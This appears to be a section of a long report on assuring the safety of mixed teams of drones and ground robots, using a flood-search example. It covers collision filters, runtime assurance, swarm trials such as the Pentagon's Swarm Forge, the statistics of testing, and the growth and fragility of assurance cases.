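Planning further ahead can help prevent deadlock. Rosetti, Pichierri and colleagues (2026), in *MROPE*, argue that barrier functions are prone to deadlock among obstacles because they react only to the present. In their method, each drone plans several steps ahead and stays on its own side of a line halfway between it and each neighbour. It also replaces nearby obstacles with a single ellipse of free space, so planning doesn't get slower as obstacles multiply. The halfway line suits drones that are alike. If the two drones in the braking example had to stop on their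 own sides, the one with weaker braking would need 25 metres, so they would have to start 50 metres apart.

A filter can also work as designed but receive the wrong positions. Suppose the 12 flood drones with pressure sensors are meant to fly at 40 metres and the other maker's drones at 20. If the air pressure falls and the first group sinks to 23 metres, the filter still calculates a gap of 20 metres, although the real gap is only 3 metres.

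### Backups that are safe only one at a time

Suppose one maker's drones climb to 60 metres when they lose the link, and the other's land on the spot. Each fallback is sensible alone, but if the link fails while a drone that climbs is directly below one that lands, the two may collide.

A fallback can also cause damage when many machines use it at once. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a light show with 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical fault, as many as 440 of them tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River, and almost 350 were lost in the water. Nobody was hurt. Landing is usually a good fallback for a drone, but these drones were over a river. The fallback also created a hazard when Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan.

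Even a single machine may need several backups, and F3269 allows for this. A drone might have one for avoiding the ground, another for avoiding aircraft and a third for staying out of forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to combine them. Engineers can build one system that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying all three, which works better but costs more and takes longer. Or they can keep the backups separate and deal with the most urgent danger first. This is easier to verify, but a drone that pulls up to miss the ground might enter forbidden airspace, which over a flooded town could contain a rescue helicopter.

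Another approach is to check the escape plan during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that engineers don't have to prove beforehand that the backup is always safe. The system accepts a new command only after checking that a safe escape will still exist afterwards. If the check fails, it follows the last escape plan that passed. The paper applied this to teams of robots and groups of F-16s, and proved that the aircraft would not collide even though their neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

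For the flood search, such a plan would have to cover all the machines that might get in one another's way. When the two drones lose the link, each would need to be already carrying its half of a plan that works for both. Engineers would also have to decide how long a plan remains valid, because another machine may have moved into the planned path since it was made.

### How many machines have filters handled?

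Learned filters have handled the largest teams, though mostly in simulation. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) reported safety rates of 100% with 16 or 32 simulated drones, 99.8% with 64 and 99.3% with 128. Its successor, *GCBF+* (2024), trained a filter with 8 agents and tested it with over 1,000 in a space without obstacles. Each agent considers only the neighbours it can detect, so the same filter can run in a team of any size.

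Gadipudi and colleagues went further and removed the filter after training. Their robots learned from commands that a central filter had corrected. They also learned to copy the filter's corrections in artificial near-collisions, which the filter would otherwise have kept them from encountering. Robots trained in groups of three had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With 20 robots starting from random positions, 3.3% of simulated runs included a collision. Each robot needed 0.6 milliseconds to choose a command, regardless of team size.

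In the same study, robots trained by a standard learning method with the filter running collided in 98.3% of runs without it. The filter had corrected their dangerous commands, so they had never learned to avoid giving them. A good safety record with a filter running is therefore poor evidence of how safe the robots would be if it failed.

Teams of real machines have been much smaller. Gadipudi and colleagues flew up to five small drones, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without touching anything. Rosetti and colleagues had four drones follow a ground robot. *Distributed 3D Leader-Follower Formation Control with Field-of-View Safety via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) used three. The outdoor swarm in the previous section had eight, but it checked for collisions differently.

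Laboratory tests can also make the problem easier by supplying accurate positions. Both the three-drone and the five-drone tests used motion capture, in which cameras around the room track each drone. In Gadipudi and colleagues' flights without contact, the centres of two drones came as close as 18 centimetres, and their propellers would have touched at 13 centimetres. A flood drone whose satellite position could be wrong by a few metres would need a much larger gap.

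### Certificates exchanged at run time

The two drones in the braking example could fly closer together if each had information about what the other would do. Conditional safety certificates, often called ConSerts, provide this information. Before deployment, engineers list the guarantees each machine can give and the conditions each guarantee requires. During operation, the machine checks which conditions hold and reports the best guarantee it can currently give. SESAME, an EU-funded project on safe and secure multi-robot systems, worked on using these certificates in robot teams.

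A drone watching a ford might have three levels:

- a water-level reading every 5 seconds, if the wind is low, the radio link is good and the battery has enough charge;
- a picture once a minute, if the link is weak;
- no guarantee, in any other conditions.

The ground vehicle's certificate might allow it to enter the water only while a drone offers the first level. This resembles the contracts in the previous section, except that the machines keep checking whether the assumptions are true.

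The main difficulty is that a guarantee can end while the team still depends on it. If crossing takes a minute, a certificate that is true now but may lapse in 10 seconds isn't enough. The drone must guarantee readings for the whole crossing, or the vehicle needs a safe way out without them. The drones closing at 20 metres per second have the same problem. If they rely on a certificate that both will brake, and it lapses when they are 60 metres apart, they can't return to the cautious rule, which requires 100 metres.

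Schierman's *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* describes a related design for fleets of drones, in which monitors check contracts at every level, from keeping an aircraft steady to dividing up the mission. One difficulty is that the contracts use different kinds of mathematics. A contract for steady flight might limit the error in a drone's position, while one for the mission might require events to happen in a certain order. Engineers have to work out whether a small breach of the flight contract will cause a breach of the mission contract.

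### When a member is faulty or hostile

A certificate can be wrong if the machine that issues it is faulty or compromised. A drone with a damaged sensor may report the wrong position, and one under an attacker's control may signal that it will brake and then speed up.

TII's *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety* proposes applying zero trust, a principle from computer security, to drone swarms. Under this principle, no device is trusted merely because it is already inside the network. Drones would authenticate every contact and check one another's reports. If one drone detected something unusual, others would look for it too, and they would discount that drone's data if the data seemed wrong. A more capable drone might take control of one that is behaving erratically. The proposal also draws on programmed shutdown, modeled on the way diseased cells destroy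 themselves.

Authentication would stop a stranger from impersonating a flood drone, but it wouldn't detect a bad sensor on a genuine drone. Cross-checking can detect one if the other drones have independent information. The 12 drones with pressure sensors would confirm one another's wrong heights, and the other maker's 12 would disagree with them, so a vote would be tied.

The team also has to respond carefully when it stops trusting a drone's reports. The drone is still in the air, so the others have to avoid it using their own sensors and assume that it won't brake. Shutting it down could drop it on somebody. If a controlling drone can take over its neighbours, it becomes the most valuable target for an attacker.

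False alarms would also add up. Suppose the team checks each of its 24 drones once a minute, and a healthy drone wrongly fails one check in 1,000. If one failed check were enough to exclude a drone, the team would lose a healthy one about every 42 minutes. It could wait for two or three failed checks in a row, but a hostile drone would then have another minute or two to act. TII's proposal outlines these ideas but gives no results showing how well they work.

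### What a monitor can't see or fix

A monitor can act only on what the machines can measure or infer. In the flood search, the vehicle may enter the ford if the latest reading is below 35 centimetres. But if the flood has washed away part of the road, the water could be 2 metres deep with its surface still at the expected level, and the monitor would correctly report that the reading is within its limit. Other hazards are difficult to measure, such as a drone's noise drowning out somebody calling for help.

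Some monitors also check too little. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly check whether a vehicle's next movement is safe, not whether it can still complete its mission. A flood drone might safely avoid 20 obstacles in a row but use so much power that it can't get home. The framework checks whether a command leaves the vehicle enough budget to reach its checkpoints. A similar check could have the drone turn back while it still has enough charge.

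Adding monitors also has drawbacks. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance makes a system more complex, with more parts that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in. They advise against it if a simple controller can do the job and engineers can verify it directly. For example, a drone that only hovers as a radio relay may not need a second controller.

Finally, there may be no safe fallback. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, though it can circle if there is room. A ground vehicle halfway across a ford when the river surges may be in danger whether it stops, continues or turns back. A monitor can then select only the least dangerous option, which may still be unsafe. Before the vehicle enters the water, the monitor should therefore check whether it would still have a way out if the river rose, the drone left and the link failed during the next minute. If not,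 the vehicle should stay on the bank, even if somebody is waiting on the other side.

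## How can a large mixed team be tested, and how much evidence is enough?

A monitor that keeps a ground vehicle on the riverbank relies on estimates of how fast the river can rise and how long a crossing takes, and engineers have to check these estimates in trials. They can test a single machine in the design they intend to use, but with a team they first have to decide which version of the team to test.

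### Counting the teams

Suppose each of the three types of machine in the flood search can run any of three software versions. That makes 9 variants and 45 possible pairings, including pairs of the same variant. If the versions are spread evenly, a single mission will contain all 45. But two drones at opposite ends of the town never meet, so the mission doesn't test how they interact. They have to approach each other head-on before testers can see that one turns left to avoid a collision and the other turns right.

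Machines also drop out during a mission. The earlier count of 1,183 combinations treats all machines of a type as identical. If the surviving machines are counted by software version, the total rises to about 17.4 million, not including differences in the operators, the weather or the radio link.

### How many missions without a failure?

Suppose the rescuers want to show that fewer than 1 mission in 1,000 ends in a serious failure, such as a drone injuring somebody. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing *n* missions without a serious failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 2,995. After 2,995 missions without a serious failure, they can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

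| Missions without a failure | Failure rate they rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | 1 in 20 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure in the trial raises the third figure to about 4,740. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, the count strictly has to start again, because the software is a new version.

At 10 missions a day, 2,995 missions take about 10 months. Repeating the trial for all 1,183 combinations would take about 3.5 million missions, or 970 years at the same rate. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real floods, so nearly 3,000 searches in calm daylight would give the rescuers little evidence about how the team would perform in a storm at night.

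### When does evidence carry over?

Engineers can reuse some test results when a drone lands and the team's configuration changes. A thermal camera's ability to pick out a person from 40 metres doesn't depend on how many ground vehicles are working, so one set of camera tests covers many configurations. However, the number of drones sharing the radio channel does affect whether position reports arrive on time.

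When a requirement gets steadily harder to meet as a team grows or shrinks, engineers can sometimes test only the hardest case. If 24 drones can share the channel without delays, 20 should manage too. But a smaller team needs more from its batteries, because each drone has to fly further to cover the same town. The team would therefore need one trial at full strength for radio delays and another at its smallest permitted size for endurance. Even this reasoning can fail if one of the four missing drones was relaying messages, because the remaining 20 may then communicate worse than all 24 did.

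Contracts can also carry evidence over when one drone replaces another, provided they cover everything that the machines share.

Engineers could also fly missions with whatever mix of machines is available and pool the results. This gives a fair average but can hide a dangerous configuration. Suppose the team loses its relay drone in 1 mission in 1,000, and half of those missions fail and no others do. The overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, which meets the target, even though anyone stranded in a mission without the relay faces a 50% chance of failure. A trial of 2,995 missions has about a 22% chance of having no failures.

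### Covering every pair of conditions

Many faults need only two conditions to coincide, such as a weak link and a small team. Engineers can therefore choose tests so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Four conditions with three settings each have 81 combinations, but nine missions are enough to cover every pair:

| Mission | Wind | Radio link | Light | Drones flying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
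| 1 | Calm | Good | Day | 24 |
| 2 | Calm | Weak | Dusk | 18 |
| 3 | Calm | Lost | Night | 12 |
| 4 | Moderate | Good | Dusk | 12 |
| 5 | Moderate | Weak | Night | 24 |
| 6 | Moderate | Lost | Day | 18 |
| 7 | Strong | Good | Night | 18 |
| 8 | Strong | Weak | Day | 12 |
| 9 | Strong | Lost | Dusk | 24 |

No mission in the table combines strong wind, a lost link and darkness, so the tests would miss a fault that needs all three. The table also doesn't specify timing, although losing the link could be fatal when a vehicle is halfway across the ford and only an inconvenience before it enters. Each pair appears only once, which may not be enough to reveal a fault that occurs one time in ten.

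### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulated missions are much cheaper than real ones. Suppose two drones collide in 1 of every 100,000 randomly chosen scenarios, and each scenario takes a second to run. Random testing would take about 28 hours on average to find the first collision. A search can find one sooner by measuring how close the drones come in each run, keeping the scenarios with the smallest gaps, and making small changes to them.

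Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, describe earlier work in which an evolutionary search of this kind found obstacle-avoidance failures that manual and random tests often missed. They instead use language models to write the scenarios. They tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room, in order, without hitting obstacles.

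One model took descriptions of the robot, the room and the safety requirements as input and wrote four scenarios at a time. A second model criticised them, and the first revised them before the simulation ran. The researchers used two models because a single model tended to approve its own work. If the robot crashed often or missed too many tiles, the software requested similar scenarios to explore the weakness. Otherwise it requested scenarios unlike the recent ones. Everything ran on a laptop, and the researchers report that the method found more hazards than the baseline methods.

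The aim of testing is to find dangers that engineers don't know about. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Once engineers know that a scenario is unsafe, they can change the design or restrict where the robot works.

A scenario for the flood team would be much harder to write than a layout of obstacles. It would have to specify which messages arrive late, which operator is busy and which map each machine holds. If the description given to the model omits that both drone fleets share a radio channel, the model is unlikely to write a scenario in which the channel is full.

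Searching also works best when there is some sign that a failure is getting closer. A search can follow the gap between two drones as it shrinks, but it has nothing to follow if a program fails only when two messages arrive in the same millisecond. Searching doesn't measure risk either. If a search aimed at collisions finds ten, the rescuers still don't know how often drones will collide in service.

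### The gap between simulation and field

At one second per run, a single computer could simulate all 3.5 million missions in 41 days, but the results would only show how the team behaves in the simulator. If there is a 5% chance that the simulator leaves out something that regularly causes failures, only a comparison with real machines can reduce that chance, no matter how many missions are simulated.

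Building a simulator that people can trust is slow. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, with John Robert, 2026) describes the one that the US military needed for its F-35 fighter. The programme underestimated the difficulty at first, abandoned its design and started again. The second simulator, which the paper calls a gold standard, let testers study combat too dangerous or expensive to stage. But it was ready only after factories had built more than 1,000 aircraft, and testers then found problems that would have been cheaper to fix earlier.

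The F-35 is one type of aircraft with one main contractor, whereas a simulator for the flood team would need accurate models of three machines from different makers, their radios, the river and three tired people. Even the simple robots in the cloakroom crowded the fire exit for four times as long in reality as in a detailed simulation.

Schmidt and Guertin also warn that swarms that look flawless in controlled tests can fail when an enemy jams their radios. Their examples of problems troops have discovered too late include a drone that couldn't link to a Navy ship and an AI guidance system that failed under jamming. The paper gives no figures for how often such failures happen.

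### Adding machines in stages

Field trials expose what a simulator leaves out, and engineers usually limit the danger by starting small. Mobility Engineering Technology reports that OFFSET, the DARPA programme in which one commander directed about 100 machines, added more vehicles with each exercise and reached swarms of as many as 250 over four years. The swarms worked among buildings that interfered with satellite-based communication, often in difficult wind and heat or cold. After the second field experiment, at Fort Benning in Georgia, officials said that the programme's fast pace "requires our performers to take risks", according to Defense Daily's *DARPA Conducts Second Experimental Autonomous 'Swarming' Test*.

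OFFSET showed that a large mixed swarm can complete missions in a built-up area, but this is weak evidence about the reliability of each vehicle. Mobility Engineering Technology mentions blocked vehicles as a challenge and gives detailed figures for the commander's workload, but it does not give the rates of vehicle breakdowns and lost messages that an assurance case would need.

Mission success can't substitute for those rates, because a large swarm can succeed while many of its members fail. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 95% chance of finishing, independently of the others, and the mission needs 80. The mission will almost certainly succeed, but there is only a 0.6% chance that every drone finishes. On average, five drones fail to finish, and each of those could fall on someone.

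Other trials have tested particular faults. Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman takes part in DARPA swarm test* reports that a swarm reassigned its tasks after losing communications. Lockheed Martin (2026) describes an Army exercise in which drones formed a barrier against an opposing swarm. The barrier stayed effective after two of its drones temporarily lost contact. Both results are encouraging, but a company that chooses which fault to demonstrate is likely to choose one it has prepared for.

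Trials that combine machines from several manufacturers or countries first have to establish that the machines can communicate. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms*, the main achievement of a recent trial was a system that let British, American and Australian swarms share data instantly. A shared data format is necessary, but it doesn't ensure that machines from different manufacturers measure altitude from the same reference point.

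Small trials also miss problems that appear only in large teams. Four drones form 6 pairs that could interact, and 24 form 276. Twenty-four drones may also fill a radio channel that four barely use.

### Swarm Forge

The Pentagon's Swarm Forge project aims to shorten the whole process. In January 2026, US forces flew four small drones towards a column of inflatable tanks at Camp Blanding, Florida. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that one operator commanded three types of drone, some carrying explosives, and that one drone led the other three to their targets. An official called it the first armed drone swarm on American soil but didn't say whether or how the swarm used AI.

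The Pentagon then asked companies for swarms that could do more. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* describes the main terms:

- "heterogeneous" means command, control and autonomy software from several makers, so different aircraft from one maker don't qualify;
- at least four aircraft must operate at once at the June event;
- the project should produce "validated swarm packages" ready to transfer to military units within 90 days.

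A package includes the aircraft, the mission software, the coordination logic, the interfaces and the tactics. The Pentagon planned to hold a trial, called a Crucible, every quarter. It wanted swarms that could complete a whole mission with little operator intervention while remaining under "meaningful human command", and it wanted their control to have no single point of failure.

The definition of "heterogeneous" suits testing because it focuses on where different makers' systems meet, which is where incompatible rules are most likely. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the project, also asked for swarms that work when communications are poor. That makes the trial harder and more realistic than a demonstration with perfect communications.

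The 90-day limit leaves little time to measure reliability. Reaching 2,995 missions in 90 days would take 33 missions a day for a single configuration. If a package instead completes 20 missions at a quarterly event without a failure, that rules out a failure rate above about 14% with 95% confidence. At 20 missions a quarter, it would take more than 37 years to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. "Validated" can therefore reasonably mean that operators have seen the package work under difficult conditions, but not that its failure rate is known.

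The Pentagon also wanted swarms that could adjust their confidence thresholds and the types of target they recognise during a mission, which would weaken even that evidence. If a drone's threshold for identifying a target is 90% confidence during the trial but drops to 70% in the field, the trial no longer shows how often the drone will be wrong.

Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reports that the Pentagon received 133 submissions and chose 25 companies to demonstrate or observe at Camp Blanding from 22 to 26 June. All 25 were to receive contracts to continue the work. If any two could supply a joint swarm, there would be 300 possible pairs, each with its own interface to test.

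Little is public about how the swarms performed. Lockheed Martin says its software was "recently demonstrated" at the June event and successfully delivered offensive and defensive capabilities. The company doesn't say how many aircraft flew, how many attempts they made or what went wrong, so an outsider can't tell whether the event produced a package ready for use.

### Fielding faster than testing

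Schmidt and Guertin, both former directors of the Pentagon's office for operational testing, argue that the US military can now field software faster than it can assess it. The office independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. They cite Replicator, a drone programme that awarded contracts in as little as 110 days instead of the usual 12 to 18 months. Testing hasn't sped up to match, and the Pentagon has made large cuts to the testing office.

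The worst failures are likely to occur where systems interact. Large joint trials can test these interactions, but they are expensive and hard to organise, so programmes often cut them when money or time runs short. In the Navy's Project Overmatch, engineers delivered a capability quickly through software updates, but checking that it worked with everything else at scale was slow and complicated. The flood team would have the same problem. Installing an update on its 12 drones might take minutes, but checking that they still work with the other 18 machines could take weeks.

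Schmidt and Guertin also argue against hurrying on practical grounds. Troops who receive a system with little evidence behind it may use it cautiously or not at all, so skipping tests can delay the moment when it becomes useful. This seems plausible, given the F-16 pilots who would have switched off a system after one unnecessary pull-up. Schmidt and Guertin are obviously attached to independent testing, and they offer few measurements of the harm that undertested systems have caused. But their central claim follows from the arithmetic of Swarm Forge as much as from their experience.

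### The case for speed

Officials who want to move faster argue that delay is dangerous too. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees CDAO, told Congress in *Science and Technology Posture* (2026) that the safety of the US military depends on its ability to innovate faster than its adversaries. He wants results in months instead of years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "speed wins; speed dominates", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

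There are good reasons to use systems in the field before the evidence is complete. Evidence goes out of date when an enemy changes its jamming, so the results of a three-year trial may no longer matter by the time it ends. Field use also reveals problems that no simulator contains. Nathan Ecelbarger, whose drone association helped run the January demonstration, told DefenseScoop that red tape had prevented this type of testing at many military sites. In that case, rules blocked the trials that would have produced evidence. If the F-35 programme had built no aircraft until its simulator was ready, it would have waited years for a tool that real aircraft helped to justify.

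Delaying deployment can also do harm in the flood search. Suppose the team saves one extra person in every 20 missions and kills somebody in 1 mission in 1,000. Over 1,000 missions, it would save 50 extra people and kill one. Keeping the team out of service until engineers had completed 2,995 trial missions could lead to far more deaths than it prevented. This reasoning requires fair estimates of both rates, though, and early demonstrations tend to provide better evidence of the benefits than of rare harms.

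Michael's example of speed is an Army corps that used AI to write an operations order in six weeks instead of six to nine months. Officers can correct a document before anybody acts on it, but it is too late to correct a drone's decision once the drone has hit the wrong target. Hegseth also asked CDAO to report at least monthly on how quickly its leading AI projects were deployed. If a programme measures only speed, its managers will tend to regard a long trial as a failure, so they should report missions flown, faults and near misses alongside delivery dates.

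### Limited release and monitoring

Rescuers can move the team from a test area to a crowded town in stages. After 59 missions without a failure, they might let it search empty farmland, and after 299, evacuated streets. The drones could fly over crowds only when the evidence supported a much lower failure rate. Each stage adds evidence while limiting who is at risk if the estimated failure rate is wrong, but missions over farmland reveal little about how drones behave when many of them gather above one roof.

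Schmidt and Guertin recommend a similar approach for software. Every change would trigger automatic checks that older functions still work, and updates would first go through a limited trial that operators could quickly reverse. In the flood search, engineers might install an update on 2 of the 24 drones and watch them for a week.

Releasing the update to two of the 24 drones first would catch a fault that affects a drone by itself. It could easily miss one that arises only when two updated drones meet, because just 1 of the 276 pairs of drones would consist of two updated machines, compared with all 276 after the full release. While the team runs both versions, an updated drone may also respond to an older one in a way that neither version's tests covered.

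Near misses can give earlier warning than accidents, but drones with wrong height readings may not detect them. An independent radar or camera would have to detect those near misses.

Frequent updates also prevent evidence from building up. If the team flies 100 missions a month and receives new software every month, no version flies more than 100 missions. Even with no failures, that is only enough to claim a failure rate below about 3%. To claim a lower rate, the rescuers would have to update less often or explain why missions flown with last month's software still count.

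## Why do assurance cases become unmanageable as teams grow?

Rescuers who want to count missions flown with last month's software as evidence have to explain in the team's assurance case why those missions are still relevant. The case also has to include the reasoning behind every other claim. A few reviewers can read the whole case for a simple machine, but the case for a large mixed team can grow faster than anybody can check it, and parts of it can go out of date during a single mission.

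### A piece of the argument

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly introduced at the University of York. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes its main elements. A goal states a claim, and a strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one. Context gives the conditions under which a claim applies, and a solution points to evidence.

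The table shows a fragment for ground vehicles that have to cross a ford in the flood search.

| Element | Content | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | No ground vehicle is ever in water deeper than 50 cm | The case's top claim |
| Context | The river rises by no more than 0.5 cm per second, and every machine runs approved software | Sets the limits of Goal 1 |
| Strategy | Argue separately about the vehicle, the drone's messages to it and the operators | Goal 1 |
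| Goal 2 | A vehicle enters only if the latest reading is below 35 cm, and gets out within 20 seconds of a reading of 35 cm or more | Strategy |
| Goal 3 | While a vehicle is in the ford, a drone sends it a correct water level at least every 5 seconds | Strategy |
| Goal 4 | Operators approve a crossing only if somebody has checked the road under the water since the last surge | Strategy |
| Solution A | Timed exits from a test ford with a full load | Goal 2 |
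| Solution B | Radio trials with all 24 drones flying | Goal 3 |
| Solution C | Trials in which each operator supervises 10 machines after several quiet hours | Goal 4 |

Goal 3 is a claim about interaction, so neither maker can support it alone. Goal 4 is needed because a drone that measures the water's surface can't tell whether the flood has washed the road away. An STPA hazard analysis can supply claims like these, and Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani combine STPA with GSN in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*.

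Regulators want evidence like Solution C. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. Participants wanted evidence that operators can step in when necessary, and assurance cases that state their assumptions about the system and its surroundings.

A diagram makes an argument easier to follow but doesn't improve it, as Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation*. Goal 4 would look just as well supported in the diagram even if the operators in Solution C knew that the researchers were watching for mistakes.

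### Where the growth comes from

Assurance cases for single systems are already large. Yu and colleagues mention that an air traffic control case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) uses a case with 317 elements that covers only one function of one vehicle, a car's adaptive cruise control.

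An assurance case for a team needs claims about how pairs of machines interact, as well as claims about each machine. Counting software versions separately, the flood team has 9 variants of machine and 45 pairings, including each variant with itself. If engineers need four claims about each variant and four about each pairing, the case has 36 claims about variants and 180 about how they interact. A tenth variant would add 4 claims about itself and 40 about its pairings.

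The context also changes during a mission. Ramakrishna and colleagues built an assurance case for automatic braking in a model car that follows another. They divided the argument into four situations, according to whether each car was moving or stationary, and needed to argue about only the two in which the following car was moving. The flood team's six ground vehicles alone have 64 such combinations, and someone has to work out which of them matter.

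Other changes leave evidence correct but no longer relevant. If a drone that relays messages lands to recharge, Solution B no longer describes the team in the air. The context in the fragment doesn't mention the relay, so a reviewer couldn't see the problem from the diagram. According to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, many existing cases leave their assumptions implicit, and engineers have to work out for themselves what a change affects.

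Much of the evidence also belongs to different companies. A drone maker may give the rescuers a one-page summary of its radio tests but keep the logs confidential, and the summary may not show whether the drones were sending video during the tests. An orchestrator that depends on another company's language model is even harder to assure. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the supplier may change such a model without notice, so the system's owner can't freeze the version that engineers assessed.

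Finally, updates can invalidate parts of the argument. Suppose new drone software sends readings every 8 seconds instead of every 5. Goal 3 is false. But the water can rise only 4 cm between readings and another 10 cm while the vehicle gets out, so it reaches at most 49 cm, and Goal 1 still holds. If readings came every 12 seconds, the water could reach 51 cm, and Goal 1 would fail.

An engineer who reopens everything above a changed claim would redo work that the 8-second update doesn't require. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that analyses of changes tend to be too pessimistic in this way, and that people maintain cases mostly by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors.

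### How doubt adds up

If a case needs twenty independent claims to be true, and engineers are 99% confident in each, their confidence that all twenty are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For the flood team's 216 claims, that confidence would be much lower.

| Claims that must all be true | Confidence in all, if each is at 99% | What each needs for 95% in all |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 82% | 99.7% |
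| 216 | 11% | 99.98% |

The 99.3% in the first row comes from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which examined part of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had only seven components. Barrett, Fox and colleagues thought 99.3% would be very hard to reach for any component that involved a judgement about the future, and they expected a complete case to be harder.

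Multiplying the figures assumes that the claims are independent. Barrett and colleagues also used a method that adds the doubts. Twenty doubts of 1% each add up to 20%, so confidence in all twenty claims is at least 80%, however the claims are related. The same twenty judgements could give a figure as high as 99% if one faulty river gauge would make all the claims false together and nothing else could make any of them false.

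Confidence in a claim also depends on how the argument is structured. Barrett and colleagues suggest that making several different arguments for the same claim might help. If either of two independent arguments would be enough to support Goal 3, and engineers are 90% confident in each, they can be 99% confident that at least one is sound. That calculation doesn't hold if both arguments rely on Solution B, because the arguments are no longer independent.

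The result is also easy to misread. A confidence of 82% doesn't mean an 18% chance that somebody will drown, because an operator could approve a crossing without the check that Goal 4 requires and the road could still be sound. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to a weather forecaster's record, which describes how often forecasts of this kind turn out to be right and is separate from any probability given in the forecast itself.

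For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who write these cases for a living. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods for assessing confidence, one had a positive opinion, and only two had used such a method on a real system. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers might trust it. The interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts, so the proportions may not apply to the whole profession.

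Their objections have some support. Diemert and colleagues recount that two researchers, Graydon and Holloway, had little success reproducing the worked examples behind several numerical methods and got some implausible results. The methods also need many numbers. One requires four for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. A case with 300 bottom claims and 200 higher ones would need 1,800 numbers, most of them based on opinion.

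Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for writing assurance cases. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the method bases confidence on how strong the supporting argument is, what counts against it and which doubts remain, without reducing these to a single measurement.

Even if no one accepts the 99% figure, the arithmetic shows that a case that needs 216 claims to be true is fragile unless nearly all of them are close to certain. Engineers can respond by finding better evidence, adding independent arguments or designing the team so that its safety depends on fewer claims.

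### AERoS and the cloakroom

*AERoS* (2023) is a process for building a robot swarm's safety case while engineers design the swarm. It adapts guidance on machine learning, and its example is a swarm that collects, stores and returns coats at events with 50 to 10,000 people. At each of six stages, engineers fill in a standard argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and together these arguments form the safety case.

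In Stage 1, engineers set the scope before choosing an algorithm. They describe the robots, the building and the collective behaviour they want. They also identify swarm-level hazards, such as robots blocking an important route, and trace how a fault in one robot could spread through its neighbours.

In stage 2, engineers turn the hazards into measurable requirements. Robots in the cloakroom must travel slower than 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of a trained worker, and slower than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest. Outside the delivery area, every robot must move at least once every 100 seconds. Some requirements limit how much worse the swarm may perform when 10% of the robots lose all communication or half have motor faults. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked all but one in simulation.

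In stage 3, engineers decide what data each robot may use and what the tests must include. A cloakroom robot, for example, can exchange data only with robots within 5 metres, and the tests have to include communication failures.

In stage 4, engineers write rules for the individual robots, or let software evolve those rules, until the swarm does its job in tests. They log the reasons for their choices because the link between one robot's rules and the swarm's behaviour is hard to reconstruct later.

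Stage 5 is verification, and the method depends on the requirement. A faulty wheel is difficult to describe in a formal model, so engineers would test it in simulation or on real robots. Model checking suits questions such as how long robots stand still. This stage can produce results like the fire-exit violations in the cloakroom study described earlier.

In stage 6, engineers put the behaviour on real robots. They record where they expect reality to differ from the tests, then try the swarm in a controlled area where someone can shut down every robot. If they find a problem at any stage, they return to an earlier one.

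The process provides for engineers to make an assurance argument about collective behaviour, which standards for single robots do not. But it would cover only part of the flood search. The rescuers could apply it separately to each make of drone, and neither application would cover what happens when drones of different makes meet. It would also have no obvious way to cover Goal 3, which involves a drone and a ground vehicle.

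AERoS includes human operators only as numerical limits. A trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots, and no more than five robots may request that person's help at once. AERoS has no stage for testing whether one person can monitor 20 robots, or for deciding what a sixth robot that needs help should do while it waits.

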